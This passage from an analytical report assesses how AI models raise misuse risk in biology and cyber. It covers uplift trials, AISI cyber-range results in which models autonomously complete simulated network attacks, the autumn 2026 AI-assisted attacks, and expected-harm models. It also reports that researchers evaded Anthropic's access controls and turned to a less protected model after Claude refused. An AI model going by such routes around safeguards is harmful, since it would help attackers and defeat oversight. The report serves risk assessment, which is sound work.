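These trials are the nearest thing to a published series, and critical errors do not fall steadily across them. Participants with Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than those with Opus 4.5, although Opus 4.6 was the stronger model on most tests. They had one day less, which may explain some of the difference, and in groups of ten, a few unusually good or bad protocols can move the average a lot. The comparison group also changed, from 11 people with only the internet in the Opus 4.5 trial to a group of six for the other two models in the later card. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better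 than those six people, but only that it did better "on average" than the Opus 4.6 group.

This series is a weak basis for forecasting because the predicted date depends heavily on which model the trend starts from. Anthropic would regard an average below 1.8 critical failures as notable. From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the average fell by 2.3 in about two months, and at that pace it would have reached 1.8 in June 2026. From Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, it fell by 1.3 in four and a half months, which puts the date in late December. Neither forecast can be checked against the same trial, because Anthropic had dropped it from its list of tests by June.

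The average also doesn't show whether anyone wrote a protocol without a critical failure, which matters most to an attacker. Nobody in any of the three groups did, and the best attempts with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview each had two critical failures. Counting critical failures therefore shows improvement, even though the number of usable protocols stayed at zero. Zero out of 12 is weak reassurance, because a true success rate of 20% would produce that result about 7% of the time.

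Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols by itself, and these averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than those the biologists wrote with its help. A trained user therefore added little to what the model could already do on written work. Uplift on written work will probably rise as models improve, since a user can hand in the model's answer, but a user can't do this with laboratory work.

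After April, the exercises changed with nearly every major model. For Mythos Preview, ten biologists working alone wrote plans for a hypothetical biological catastrophe. For Claude Mythos 5, released in June, Anthropic gave a similar task to five teams, each with a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan still had critical gaps. The teams had more skills than the individuals, so their results do not show how much the newer model contributed.

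The most striking result for Mythos 5 came from a defensive exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop from a hypothetical disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the generalist pairs outscored all the specialist pairs, which suggests that the model made up for the missing expertise. But with only six pairs, generalists would get the two highest scores by chance one time in five even if the groups were equally good, so the result is better evidence that the gap had narrowed than that generalists had pulled ahead.

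When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 in September, the order reversed. According to Anthropic, the two specialist pairs scored slightly higher than the three generalist pairs, although graders could not reliably tell their work apart. Seven of the nine participants asked in September thought they could not have completed the task without the model, but neither round included pairs working without it to test this.

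Graders' estimates of the time saved look even less like a trend. For Mythos 5, they thought the crop plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Anthropic used different scenarios for Claude Mythos 5.2, the latest model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes an estimate of 15 working days from its card, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September. The fall between June and September more probably reflects the change of task than a decline in the models' usefulness, and Anthropic itself compares only the 8.4 and 15 day estimates. No plan in that series had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and some of the teams' difficulties came from the software around the model.

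Expert ratings provide a steadier measure. Anthropic asks specialists in biology and defence to work with each model and rate its help from 0 to 4. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, a 3 means it is comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it is comparable to a world-leading one. The median biology rating was 2 for both Mythos Preview in April and Mythos 5.1 in September. Biologists who had tried both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated the newer model the same or lower. The ratings give no sign of a rapid rise in uplift, though a five-point scale is too coarse to register small gains and experts may expect more of each new model.

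These trials are therefore good evidence that recent models help trained people with written work, and fair evidence that Mythos Preview helped more than Opus 4.6. They cannot provide a rate of increase to extrapolate. Mowshowitz doubts that the method would give advance warning of a sudden change, and wants Anthropic to specify what result would cross its next threshold. A more useful series of trials would use the same exercise for several models, even after better exercises became available, and recruit a new comparison group each time.

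### Why better advice may not raise success

A model can improve greatly at one part of a task without making its users much more successful. Suppose repairing an engine takes three steps: finding the fault, ordering the right part and fitting it. A beginner has a 20% chance of finding the fault and a 50% chance of getting each of the other steps right. If the steps are independent, the chance of a successful repair is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%.

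Now suppose that successive models help only with finding the fault.

| Chance of finding the fault | Chance of a successful repair |
|---|---|
| 20% (no model) | 5% |
| 40% | 10% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 100% | 25% |

At first, the model's improvement carries over in full, and each doubling in the first step doubles the number of repairs. Once every beginner can find the fault, the success rate stops at 25%, however much better the next model is at diagnosis. For any number of independent steps:

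chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a model improves only the first step, the overall chance of success cannot exceed the product of the other steps' probabilities. The model can therefore multiply that chance by at most 1 ÷ p₁, where p₁ is the probability that people complete the first step without it. The largest possible gain is fivefold if they already complete the step 20% of the time, but only about 11% if they complete it 90% of the time.

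A test score can therefore keep rising while uplift stays flat, and uplift can also rise suddenly. If the next model also ensures that nobody orders the wrong part, the success rate doubles from 25% to 50%, which a forecaster who had watched only diagnosis would not have expected. So a run of small effects is poor evidence about the next model unless the forecaster knows which step is limiting people's success.

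In the Active Site study, only 18% of participants with models succeeded at the virus production task, so even perfect help with DNA assembly could not have raised the share who completed all three core tasks above 18%. Reaching 18% would still have been a large increase from the actual rate of about 5%.

Real steps are rarely independent, because someone who is careful at one tends to be careful at the next. People can also try again. With three attempts, a 50% chance of success becomes 87.5%, provided that each failure is obvious and uses little time or material. A model that helps its user notice failures early can therefore increase the success rate on a step it cannot perform. Steps remain difficult when a failure takes weeks to appear or uses up something hard to replace. Anthropic's teams rated Mythos 5 least helpful with acquisition and production, the stages that depend most on the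 physical world.

### How much of the difficulty is tacit?

Many sceptics of AI uplift think a lack of tacit knowledge will continue to hold novices back. Parry and colleagues note that experts disagree considerably about how important tacit knowledge is. Part of the disagreement arises because people use the term for anything from a steady hand to the judgement of a scientist with twenty years' experience.

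In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, written for SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the idea of a "tacit knowledge" barrier makes very different skills look like a single large obstacle. They sort the skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without it. Carrying out a whole protocol in order, or recognising common failures, takes weeks to months. Adapting a protocol to local conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest route to misuse does not require it. In their view, biosecurity should not rely on people's lack of laboratory experience.

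Their evidence that ordinary people can learn the basic skills is mostly counts of students. US institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, an international competition in engineering biological systems. These figures show that the skills are common, but they are weaker evidence of what someone working alone could learn, because most students have teachers and use laboratories that somebody else has set up.

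Their timetable helps interpret the Active Site trial, whose 39 four-hour sessions come to 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. By SecureBio's estimates, that is enough to learn the manual techniques but barely enough to learn to run a whole protocol. The low completion rate is therefore weak evidence about what a determined person could do in a year. This applies with or without AI, and Jia and colleagues leave the effect of AI on these barriers to a later article.

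The opposing case rests on the history of weapons programmes. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that programmes with money, materials and trained scientists still struggled because essential know-how belonged to particular teams and was hard to move or write down. Novices with good instructions should have even more trouble than these professionals did. Anthropic similarly warns, in discussing its own protocol exercise, that a large gap would remain between having a perfect written protocol and carrying it out, because the work is difficult even for experts.

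The two sides disagree most about what counts as success. State programmes usually wanted reliable weapons in quantity, which required scaling up and consistent quality. Jia and colleagues consider someone who needs a much simpler process to work once. The history is a good guide to ambitious projects but a weaker one to crude attempts. It does not show that crude attempts would cause a catastrophe, so a forecaster who accepts SecureBio's argument about skills still has to estimate how much harm the simplest route could do.

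Models may also help with practical skill, not only with knowledge. In the trial described in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, they seemed to help most with growing cells, which depends heavily on careful handling, and not with DNA assembly, which began on a computer. The models may have helped people learn to grow cells by answering questions as they practised, but misled them on DNA assembly, even though it seemed better suited to a language model.

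The need for expert judgement may prove the more lasting barrier. In April, Anthropic's testers reported that Mythos Preview tended to propose complicated designs over simple ones and was overconfident in speculative claims. They reported similar faults in Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, and Mowshowitz quotes passages on Mythos 5.2 that describe "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". Experts testing Mythos 5.1 tended to catch its errors if they knew how to challenge it, while less knowledgeable users carried the errors forward. Some experts found Mythos Preview most helpful in the areas they knew least about, but one of them cautioned that people are also worst at spotting mistakes in those areas.

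Better models may help trained people sooner than novices if the models still need an expert to criticise their plans. That need could end quickly if models become good at criticising their own plans. In June, an outside panel found Mythos 5 more self-critical than Mythos Preview.

### What biology benchmarks measure

Benchmarks would be a good substitute for trials if they tested the steps that hold people back. Most test factual knowledge and short written problems, and leave out long projects and practical work. The large gains that Zhang and colleagues measured suggest that a model's benchmark performance carries over, at least in part, to people who use it to answer the same kind of question.

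A more capable model does not necessarily help its users more. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) reports a trial in which 1,298 people decided what might be wrong in a described medical case and what to do about it. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. The problem lay in how people and models interacted, and neither standard medical benchmarks nor tests with simulated patients predicted it.

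The models in that trial, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old, and people given a brief medical scenario may try less hard than someone with a long-term goal. Still, the result is a strong reason not to assume that users will score as well as the model does on its own. If newer models learn to ask for missing details and make their main advice hard to overlook, uplift could rise sharply without any increase in medical knowledge.

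Anthropic's results show a similar mismatch between a model's test scores and its usefulness to experts. On a set of virology questions with images, experts averaged 22% and Mythos Preview scored 57%. Yet the typical expert who worked with Mythos Preview rated it as a useful time-saver, one level below a knowledgeable specialist. This is probably because the test supplies the questions, while part of an expert's usefulness is deciding what to ask.

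Scores can also change for reasons unrelated to ability. On a long virology exercise, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below both Mythos Preview's 0.81 and the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers, which left out small steps that earn marks, and does not believe the model had become less capable. This explanation is plausible, but it means that some earlier increases may have come from longer answers. Anthropic adds that AI tends to perform worse in real work than on well-specified tests, and that its models' scientific ability declines quickly when users guide them badly.

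Trials with people are also an imperfect standard. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* argues that researchers should study the person and the model together, but predicts that controlled studies will overestimate performance in some respects and badly underestimate it in others.

The most useful benchmark for forecasting would probably use real questions from novices, including vague and mistaken ones, and focus on the steps where earlier participants failed. Developers could build such a test from the Active Site transcripts and easily run it on each new model. A higher score would show that a known cause of failure was disappearing. The medical trial suggests that developers would still need to check the results against real users from time to time, because people respond to answers in ways that a fixed set of questions cannot capture.

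## What does recorded misuse show about the forecasts?

Cyber is the only field where AI misuse is common enough to compare with earlier forecasts. Officials correctly predicted the kind of attacks that AI would encourage, but models improved faster than most forecasters expected. Nobody has measured how much extra damage has followed. In biology, the public record consists of a few ambiguous cases.

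### What officials expected in 2024 and 2025

In January 2024, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, a forecast for the following two years. The NCSC expected that AI would almost certainly increase the number and impact of cyber attacks, mainly by improving methods that attackers already used. It expected some attackers to benefit more than others, and graded the benefit as minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift or significant uplift.

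| Activity | Most capable states | Other states and organised crime | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching victims | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Deceiving people, for example by email | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Making malicious software | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
| Moving through a network after a break-in | Minimal | Minimal | None |
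| Stealing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The forecast in the row on moving through a network has held up worst. By April 2026, three months after the forecast period ended, a model could do this from beginning to end in a simulation. The forecast wasn't strictly wrong, but anyone who extended it by a few months would have been wrong. The NCSC had assumed that there would be no breakthrough in transformative AI, and warned that this assumption needed regular review.

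In May 2025, the agency published a longer-range forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. The agency again expected more attacks by familiar methods, and thought AI hacking tools would very probably spread to a wider range of attackers. It considered fully automated advanced attacks unlikely by 2027 because skilled people would still be needed. On the official British probability scale, "unlikely" means roughly 25% to 35%, so one such attack in 2026 would not show that the forecast was badly made.

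Neither assessment predicted how large the increase would be. Attacks were already increasing, and a prediction of "more attacks" would be correct whether they rose by 5% or tenfold. The predictions were therefore likely to come true, but of limited use for deciding how much to spend on precautions.

Research from the same period also gave little warning. Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts for hacking exercises turned out to be too low, and RAND's trial of AI-assisted hacking found no statistically significant uplift.

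### How quickly cyber skill grew

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures cyber skill by time horizon, the length of the tasks a model can complete with an 80% chance of success, which is stricter than the usual 50%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could complete 16-minute tasks at that success rate.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months. The first rate multiplies the horizon by about 2.8 in a year and the second by about 5.9. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. A separate study by Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder, also found that growth had sped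 up, with a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

AISI's estimate does not depend much on any one model, because leaving one out still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The longest tasks are a bigger weakness. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI had timed experts on few of them. AISI limits how much text a model can process so that results stay comparable over time. Even with that limit, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks on every attempt, so the test could no longer measure how capable the model was.

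AISI also uses *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model must attack in a long series of linked steps. One range has 32 steps and simulates the network of a small company with no active defences, which the attacker has already entered. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. In later tests of ten attempts each, an updated version of Mythos Preview finished six times and GPT-5.5 three times, but ten attempts are too few to rank the two models. The updated Mythos Preview also finished a second range in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. Dangerous skill can therefore grow between versions of one model, without a new release.

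On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a much harder cyber range, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way through. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

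These tests were easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, one standard protection was disabled, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But the results may also understate the danger, because the models could do better with a human guide, better software or a larger budget. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

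The NCSC's 2025 forecast about full automation now looks too cautious about what models can do, at least in a simulation. The published accounts of attacks do not establish whether real attackers have achieved full automation.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, including organisations that maintain important software, and only for defensive work. It based the decision largely on tests on real software. In these tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers with very little human guidance, and turned many of them into working attacks. Defenders could use this ability to fix flaws first, but general release would have given it to attackers as well.

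Some of the supporting tests were narrower than they sound. Mythos Preview succeeded reliably in the browser test and Claude Opus 4.6 almost never did, but Anthropic had removed several of the browser's layers of protection, and nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. Outside testers concluded that it could attack small company networks with weak security on its own, and reported that it had completed a simulation that would take an expert more than ten hours.

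Anthropic cited no trial comparing attackers with and without the model. It treated a demonstrated capability as sufficient reason to limit the release, although its safety policy did not require it to. In the same document, it judged the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons to be very low but not negligible. It judged the risk from novel ones to be low, with substantial uncertainty, even if everyone had access to the model.

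Anthropic had much more direct evidence for cyber than for biology. Testers could watch the model carry out an entire cyberattack, whereas the evidence for biology consisted of expert ratings and written plans.

Anthropic's decision against general release also makes forecasts harder to score, because it may have prevented attacks that would have confirmed the warnings.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

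Official warnings came before any recorded rise in attacks. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the US and the UK, said AI would transform both attack and defence within months. Software makers then fixed flaws at record rates, but in late September Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

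On 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts still had not seen a rise in attackers exploiting flaws to match the surge in flaws discovered.

Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The NCSC's two statements do not cover quite the same thing, but the rise had apparently begun while officials were still waiting to see one. Even in cyber, where incidents are frequent, a report that no increase has been observed can be about two months out of date.

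Attackers were using automated programs that security professionals had built for authorised testing, and running them on cheap open models or on commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. The FBI had already warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the most prominent of these programs. The attacks therefore did not depend on access to the strongest models, so limiting the release of Mythos Preview could not have stopped them.

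Reports from other countries show a similar pattern. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, or fewer than seven a day. According to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026), the FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

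The NCSC did not think these were a new kind of attack. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and their tools gave them only capabilities that a typical attacker could already get. But the tools worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run. The agency said that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, though the agency warned that stealthier tools might follow.

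This pattern shows a gap in what uplift trials measure. Suppose an attacker tries 100 organisations a month and breaks into 2% of them, or two. With an automated agent, the attacker tries 2,000 a month and breaks into only 1%, or 20. In a trial that measured success per attempt, the agent would appear to have halved the attacker's ability, although the number of victims had risen tenfold. RAND's null result is therefore compatible with the rise in attacks, even ignoring the improvement in models between the two. Trials of cyber uplift would be more informative if they also measured how many attempts a person can make in a fixed time and at what cost.

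### More use of AI, but how much more damage?

The autumn statements are good evidence that attackers used AI more, but weak evidence about how much more harm they caused. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that, according to the NCSC, some attacks had caused downtime and others had given attackers a foothold inside a network. The agency's statement included no total for money lost, services interrupted or people affected, so readers cannot tell whether there were many trivial break-ins or fewer serious ones.

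Japan's figures have a similar limitation because they count reports, and one break-in at a company that stores data for others can produce many of them. Organisations may also report more readily when attacks are in the news. AI may have played a part in many of the breaches, but the total of 830 does not show how many.

Attacks can also rise sharply for other reasons. Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four 'nationally significant' cyber attacks every week* reports that the NCSC handled 204 nationally significant attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. This increase came a full year before the one the agency linked to AI. AI may have contributed to some of those attacks, but the figures do not isolate its effect.

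Conflict between states is another cause. Horne said the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and related organisations in the year to May 2026. Around 75% of these were believed to be linked to states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. A state may attack more often because its relations with another country have worsened, and would do so even without AI. According to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want, but will very probably make them faster and more efficient.

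Attributing extra damage to AI requires an estimate of what the same attackers would have done without it. Investigators can sometimes tell that an attacker used an automated agent, but this does not show that the attacker would have failed or stayed away without it. If attackers replaced their older tools with AI, the share of attacks involving AI could rise from 5% to 80% with no change in total damage.

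AI also helps defenders. Horne said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in one month. A model that finds flaws can reduce damage if defenders install the fixes in time. The NCSC's Dave Chismon expects attackers to benefit more for now, because an automated defence that makes a mistake can shut down the system it is meant to protect.

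The NCSC was right about the direction of change, the reliance on familiar methods and the spread of AI tools to more attackers. It underestimated how quickly the models' own skill would improve. Its forecasts cannot be judged on the size of the increase in harm because they gave no figure for it and nobody has measured it. The record is therefore some reason to take capability trends seriously, but it cannot be used to calculate how much harm would rise with a given rise in test scores.

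### Five cases in biology

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published a threat intelligence report on five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. It had disrupted the activity between December and August. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes work on viruses and toxins, some of it by researchers with military or state connections. Two of the cases involved applications for research funding, which come very early in a project.

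The cases show that trained scientists wanted a model's help with sensitive work and that some evaded Anthropic's access restrictions to get it. They also show a limit of one company's safeguards, because when Claude refused to help one group, the group turned to another model with weaker protections. Anthropic did not disclose which model that was or whether it answered.

According to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), Anthropic concluded that state-linked researchers were doing significant work with both peaceful and harmful uses and routinely got around its controls, but it did not regard the cases as evidence that Claude was contributing to an imminent biological threat. The cases also do not establish that anyone intended to build a weapon, or that Claude enabled work that would otherwise have failed.

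Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was even more cautious. He told Gounder that all the pathogens were existing public health threats, so studying them was not suspicious in itself. Military involvement was not proof either, because the US military also funds infectious disease research to protect its troops. To judge whether a project belonged to a weapons programme, he would want to know about the researchers' publications, their funding and any other evidence that their country had such a programme.

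The attempts to hide who was using Claude are harder to interpret. Koblentz acknowledged that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but researchers in a country where Claude is unavailable may also just want the best tools. Another expert, who spoke anonymously, thought the cases were consistent with legitimate scientists seeking the same help as their colleagues in the US and Europe. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic for finding and publishing the cases. He was concerned that the company had done so voluntarily, with no US policy requiring such risks to be assessed.

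A separate 30-day search suggests that such activity rarely stands out. Anthropic found about 35 biological research efforts associated with what it called adversarial state institutions, and judged most to be ordinary civilian science. A company that flagged every user linked to these institutions would mostly flag scientists doing normal work.

The users in these cases were already scientists, so the cases provide no evidence for Amodei's claim that AI would widen the range of people able to mount a large attack. They do strengthen the argument for running more trials with trained people.

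### Is cyber a guide to biology?

In cyber, model capability rose, and recorded misuse rose within months. RAND's agent study described AI as of April 2026, and the NCSC said attacks began increasing in September. There are four main reasons to doubt that biology would follow the same timetable.

Feedback is much faster in cyber than in laboratory work. Chismon points out that an attacker quickly learns whether an attack has worked, and that automated systems are good at using such clear signals. At its median speed, GPT-6.2 Astra could run AISI's hardest cyber range about 87 times in succession in eight weeks, the length of the Active Site trial. The novices in that trial had time for 39 laboratory sessions, and it is often unclear why an experiment failed.

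The clearest difference between cyberattacks and biological attacks is that biological attacks require physical work, so an AI agent can't carry out a whole one as it can a cyberattack. Automated laboratories could do some of that work, but they would also give suppliers and laboratory owners more chances to notice something wrong.

The number of attackers affects both how many incidents occur and how easily anyone can detect a change. If 10,000 cyber attackers each have a 1% chance of success in a year, about 100 will succeed. If AI doubles that chance, about 200 will succeed, and investigators would probably notice the increase. With ten biological attackers who start with the same 1% chance, the doubling raises the expected number of successful attacks from 0.1 to 0.2. The chance of seeing none falls only from 90% to 82%, so AI could double the risk and the record would most likely still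 show no successful attacks.

Misuse is also harder to detect in biology. Victims of cyberattacks often discover a break-in and report it, and investigators can examine the software involved. A biological project may look like legitimate research for years, as the disagreement over Anthropic's cases shows, and a failed attempt may leave no public trace.

These differences suggest that uplift will lead to incidents more slowly and less often in biology than in cyber, but not that those incidents would be less serious. Most of the recorded cyberattacks exploited weaknesses that organisations could repair, whereas a single successful release of a contagious pathogen could spread far beyond its first victims. Cyber is therefore a poor guide to how often biological attacks will happen, and a worse guide to how severe they would be.

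When the leading companies restrict their models, attackers can turn to open models or illegal access, and one group in Anthropic's biology cases did something similar. This lesson carries over better than the previous one because it depends on how people get AI rather than on how an attack works.

### What an empty record shows

Nobody has publicly traced a biological attack with mass casualties to help from AI, but this is very weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe.

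About 20 months have passed since a model first matched the best team of virologists on a written test. If the annual chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe had been 50% throughout that time, far higher than any estimate in the expert surveys, there would still have been a 31% chance of seeing none. Ruling out an annual risk of 1% at the usual 95% confidence level would take about 300 years without a catastrophe. The risk would also have to stay constant throughout, but models, their safeguards and their users change within months.

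A lack of recorded misuse also has several possible explanations. The models may provide little uplift, safeguards may have worked, almost nobody may have tried, or some people may have tried and failed unnoticed. Each explanation implies a different forecast for a more capable model with open weights. Forecasters could better distinguish these explanations with evidence about failed attempts and data on how often safeguards or suppliers stop suspicious requests.

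The same problem applies to the worst cyberattacks. We can learn a good deal about ordinary crime from hundreds of minor break-ins, but much less about the chance that one attack will disable hospitals or electricity across a country, because the methods, attackers and defences may all be different. Misuse is better recorded in cybersecurity than in any other field, but forecasts of the rarest and most serious harm there still have to rely mainly on other evidence.

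## How is a capability forecast turned into an estimate of harm?

A forecaster who correctly predicts that models will pass a hacking test may still have little idea how much damage will follow, because that also depends on how many people attack, how often they succeed and how much damage each successful attack does. Researchers combine these factors into *expected harm*, the average harm per year across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. For rare catastrophes, there would be no harm in most years and far more than the average in a few.

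### Attempts, success and harm

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses a formula that is common in other fields of risk analysis. For each type of attack:

expected harm = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success, in dollars or deaths. To find what AI adds, researchers do the calculation with AI (₁) and without it (₀), then sum the differences over all types of attack:

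added harm = Σ (N₁ × P₁ × h₁ − N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

Suppose criminals attempt a certain fraud 1,000 times a year, succeed 2% of the time and take $100,000 from each victim. The expected harm is $2 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm is $4.5 million, so AI adds $2.5 million. Either change alone would add $1 million. The other $500,000 comes from the higher success rate on the extra attempts.

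Each kind of evidence informs only some of the terms.

| | Benchmark | Trial with people | Incident record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts (N) | No | Rarely | Partly, because many failed attempts go unrecorded |
| Success (P) | Indirectly | Yes, for the steps tested | Partly, for the same reason |
| Harm (h) | No | No | Yes for common attacks, hardly at all for catastrophes |

Capability forecasts mostly predict benchmark scores, so they bear on one term of the three, and only indirectly.

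In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) propose a way to estimate the other terms from a score. They start with a scenario, defined by the attacker, the target and the type of attack, and estimate its expected harm without AI. They split N into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, and P into the probability of each step. Then they choose indicators of AI ability, such as benchmark scores, and rely on experts to judge how much a given score would change each term.

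The experts give a range for each term. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly picks a value from every range and multiplies the values together. The resulting spread of possible harms lets the researcher estimate how likely annual damage is to exceed, for example, $1 billion.

This takes a lot of expert time. In the companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated AI's effect for one scenario. To cover more scenarios, the researchers experimented with estimates from language models, which one expert checked for implausible values. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* counts both studies among the few the field now builds on, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes comprehensive modelling of AI risk as still in its infancy. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations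 for Artificial Intelligence* advises starting with a limited number of scenarios because a complete set is extremely difficult to model. The resulting total excludes harm from scenarios that were not modelled.

### A dollar figure for cyber

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published in July 2026, applies the formula to cyber and biology. For cyber, there was enough data to begin an estimate. A separate study had estimated that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and AISI had tested several models on its simulated 32-step attack.

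The researchers divided the $500 billion among ten types of attack and estimated that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in harm if anyone could use it. They then multiplied the added harm by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model, with ordinary public access set at 1.

| How the developer releases the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
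| Open weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | Under $0.01 billion |

The researchers compared the $67.9 billion in estimated harm with $1 billion, a figure from a California law on catastrophic AI risk. To bring the estimate below $1 billion, a developer's safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them. The comparison is loose because the law concerns a single incident, while most of the estimated harm comes from a very large number of small crimes.

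Most of the inputs are the researchers' own assumptions, as they say repeatedly. These include the division among types of attack, the number of extra attempts and all the release factors. Open weights come out exactly twice as harmful as public access because the researchers chose a factor of 2. The table shows what an auditor would need to measure, but it is not evidence that open release doubles the harm.

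The total also depends little on how well the model can hack. Nearly three-quarters of it comes from common, low-skill crimes, for which the researchers assumed that AI increases attempts by 10% to 20%. The same method gives $49.9 billion for a model that had never completed the simulated attack. Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, which adds $18 billion, so even a perfect forecast of that result would have revealed little about most of the estimated harm.

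Even the $18 billion is uncertain. It uses a 60% success rate from the simulation, but multiplying experts' estimates for the separate steps gave 8.4%, which would reduce the figure to about $2.5 billion. The researchers treat the disagreement as an open question. The simulation had no active defenders, so it may well overstate success against a real company, and the experts' figures were for a somewhat different kind of attack.

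Other simplifications make the estimate too low or too high. The calculation counts only additional attempts, leaving out any help AI gives to attacks that would have happened anyway. In the fraud example, this omission would lower the estimate of added harm from $2.5 million to $1.5 million. The calculation also leaves out any help AI gives defenders, which raises the estimate. If better defences cancelled 75% of the added low-skill crime, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

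The conclusion that public access would add more than $1 billion in harm a year is more reliable than any of the exact figures. Even with the lowest estimate of worldwide cybercrime, the added harm would be $13.6 billion. It would fall below $1 billion only if AI's effect were about 14 times smaller than the researchers assumed. But these figures don't subtract the harm from attacks that AI helps prevent, and nobody has published a comparable estimate of that.

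The researchers would require stronger safeguards once a model completes the whole simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, within a fixed computing budget. They do not base this proposed minimum threshold on the dollar figures because those are so uncertain. Under their statistical rule, a single success is enough, so a model is more likely to cross the threshold if it gets more attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would have a 40% chance of crossing it in ten attempts and an 87% chance in forty.

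### Why biology gets no figure

The researchers give no equivalent number for biology because they cannot observe any of the three terms. Sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that N is effectively zero, nobody has measured the success rate of a complete attempt, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can supply numbers, but there is no record of past attacks to check them against, whereas cyber estimates can be checked against breach reports and simulations.

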